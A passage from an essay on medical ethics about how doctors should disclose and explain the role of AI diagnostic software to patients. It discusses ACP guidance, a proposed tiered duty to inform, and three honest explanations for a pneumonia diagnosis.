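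The doctor who searched the chart for support could probably meet the demand to "independently explain", as well as the rationale requirement. But a patient can make this harder by asking questions. If she asks, "Could it be my heart?", a doctor who has considered her ankles and the X-ray can answer from what they saw, while one who hasn't will have to go and look, or bluff. Consent to using a tool doesn't solve the problem either, because the patient may agree to let software read her X-ray and still assume that the doctor read it too.

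*ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the ethics paper that the American College of Physicians published at the end of August 2026. The college advises doctors to err on the side of disclosure because AI is new and many people are uneasy about it, though it doesn't expect them to describe every detail of every model. It says doctors should be ready to explain what a system does and whether it suits the patient, as they already do with the results of clinical trials. The paper also calls for disclosure obligations to increase with clinical risk (Psychiatric Times, 2026), so the man considering prostate surgery should generally hear more than the patient who needs antibiotics.

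The comparison with trials suits a doctor who relies on a validated program, because the doctor can say openly that the evidence comes from elsewhere. But the college also says that AI must support physicians' independent clinical judgement rather than replace it. A doctor who had no separate view of the diagnosis might meet the demand for openness without exercising independent judgement.

Zhang proposes matching the duty to inform to the type of AI. Software that only transcribes speech would need little or no explanation, while a system that carries out treatment autonomously would need the patient's specific authorisation. The pneumonia program would count as an adviser, so the doctor would have to disclose its involvement, and explain and record why they accepted or rejected its suggestion. This is not current Chinese law, but it would have doctors answer a better question than most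 of the guidance does. "Because of the fever" is a poor answer to "Why did you accept the 80%?", since the fever was already there when the estimate was 30%. A doctor could still rationalise their answer, but it would have to mention the software.

Zhang's scheme would also make the patient responsible for the final choice when doctors and AI reach decisions together, once the doctor had explained enough. This is harder to accept, because a patient can reasonably take responsibility for preferring surgery to monitoring but can't reread the scan or check whether the software works. Telling a patient about a badly tested program doesn't make it safer for her, and Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that respecting patients' autonomy should be kept distinct from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly.

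European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar points out that most medical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision. A doctor who approves every score without checking could therefore weaken the patient's right to an explanation.

### Three honest explanations

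The doctors in the pneumonia case could be truthful without saying much more than they already did.

A doctor who had already decided could say, "I thought this was pneumonia before I looked at the software, because of your fever and the shadow on your X-ray. The software gave the same answer."

A doctor who checked the recommendation could say, "I wasn't sure at first. The software thought pneumonia was likely, so I looked at your X-ray again and considered whether your heart could be causing this. I don't think it is, so I recommend antibiotics."

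A doctor who relied on a validated tool could say, "I'm mostly going by a program. When this hospital tested it on our patients, it was right more often than our doctors were. I haven't made a separate diagnosis, but I've checked that you're the kind of patient it works well for."

| Explanation | What has to be true | What the patient might ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Own assessment | The doctor reached the diagnosis before seeing the score | "Did the software use the same X-ray?" |
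| Checked recommendation | The doctor looked again and could have changed course | "What did you think it was at first?" |
| Validated tool | The hospital's tests covered patients like this one | "Is there anything about me it doesn't know?" |

The first explanation will probably reassure patients most, so doctors may be tempted to use it when it isn't true. It can also make patients too confident, because the doctor and the software may have misread the same shadow. The third explanation sounds weakest, but if the program really is better than the doctors, it may come with the most accurate diagnosis. It also gives the patient a reason to mention something the software couldn't have known. It wouldn't be enough for the prostate operation, because the man also needs help weighing survival against incontinence. In *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje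 (2024) suggest basing consent to medical AI on shared decision-making. For a choice like his, that conversation matters more than where the recommendation came from.

A doctor who has forgotten the 30% might also sincerely choose the first explanation. The second is somewhat safer because it mostly describes what the doctor did, such as looking at the film again.

The doctor who accepted the score and then searched the chart can't truthfully give any of the three. That doctor could truthfully say, "I accepted the software's pneumonia score, then found some things in the chart that fit it." Most patients, on hearing that, would ask the doctor to examine them properly.
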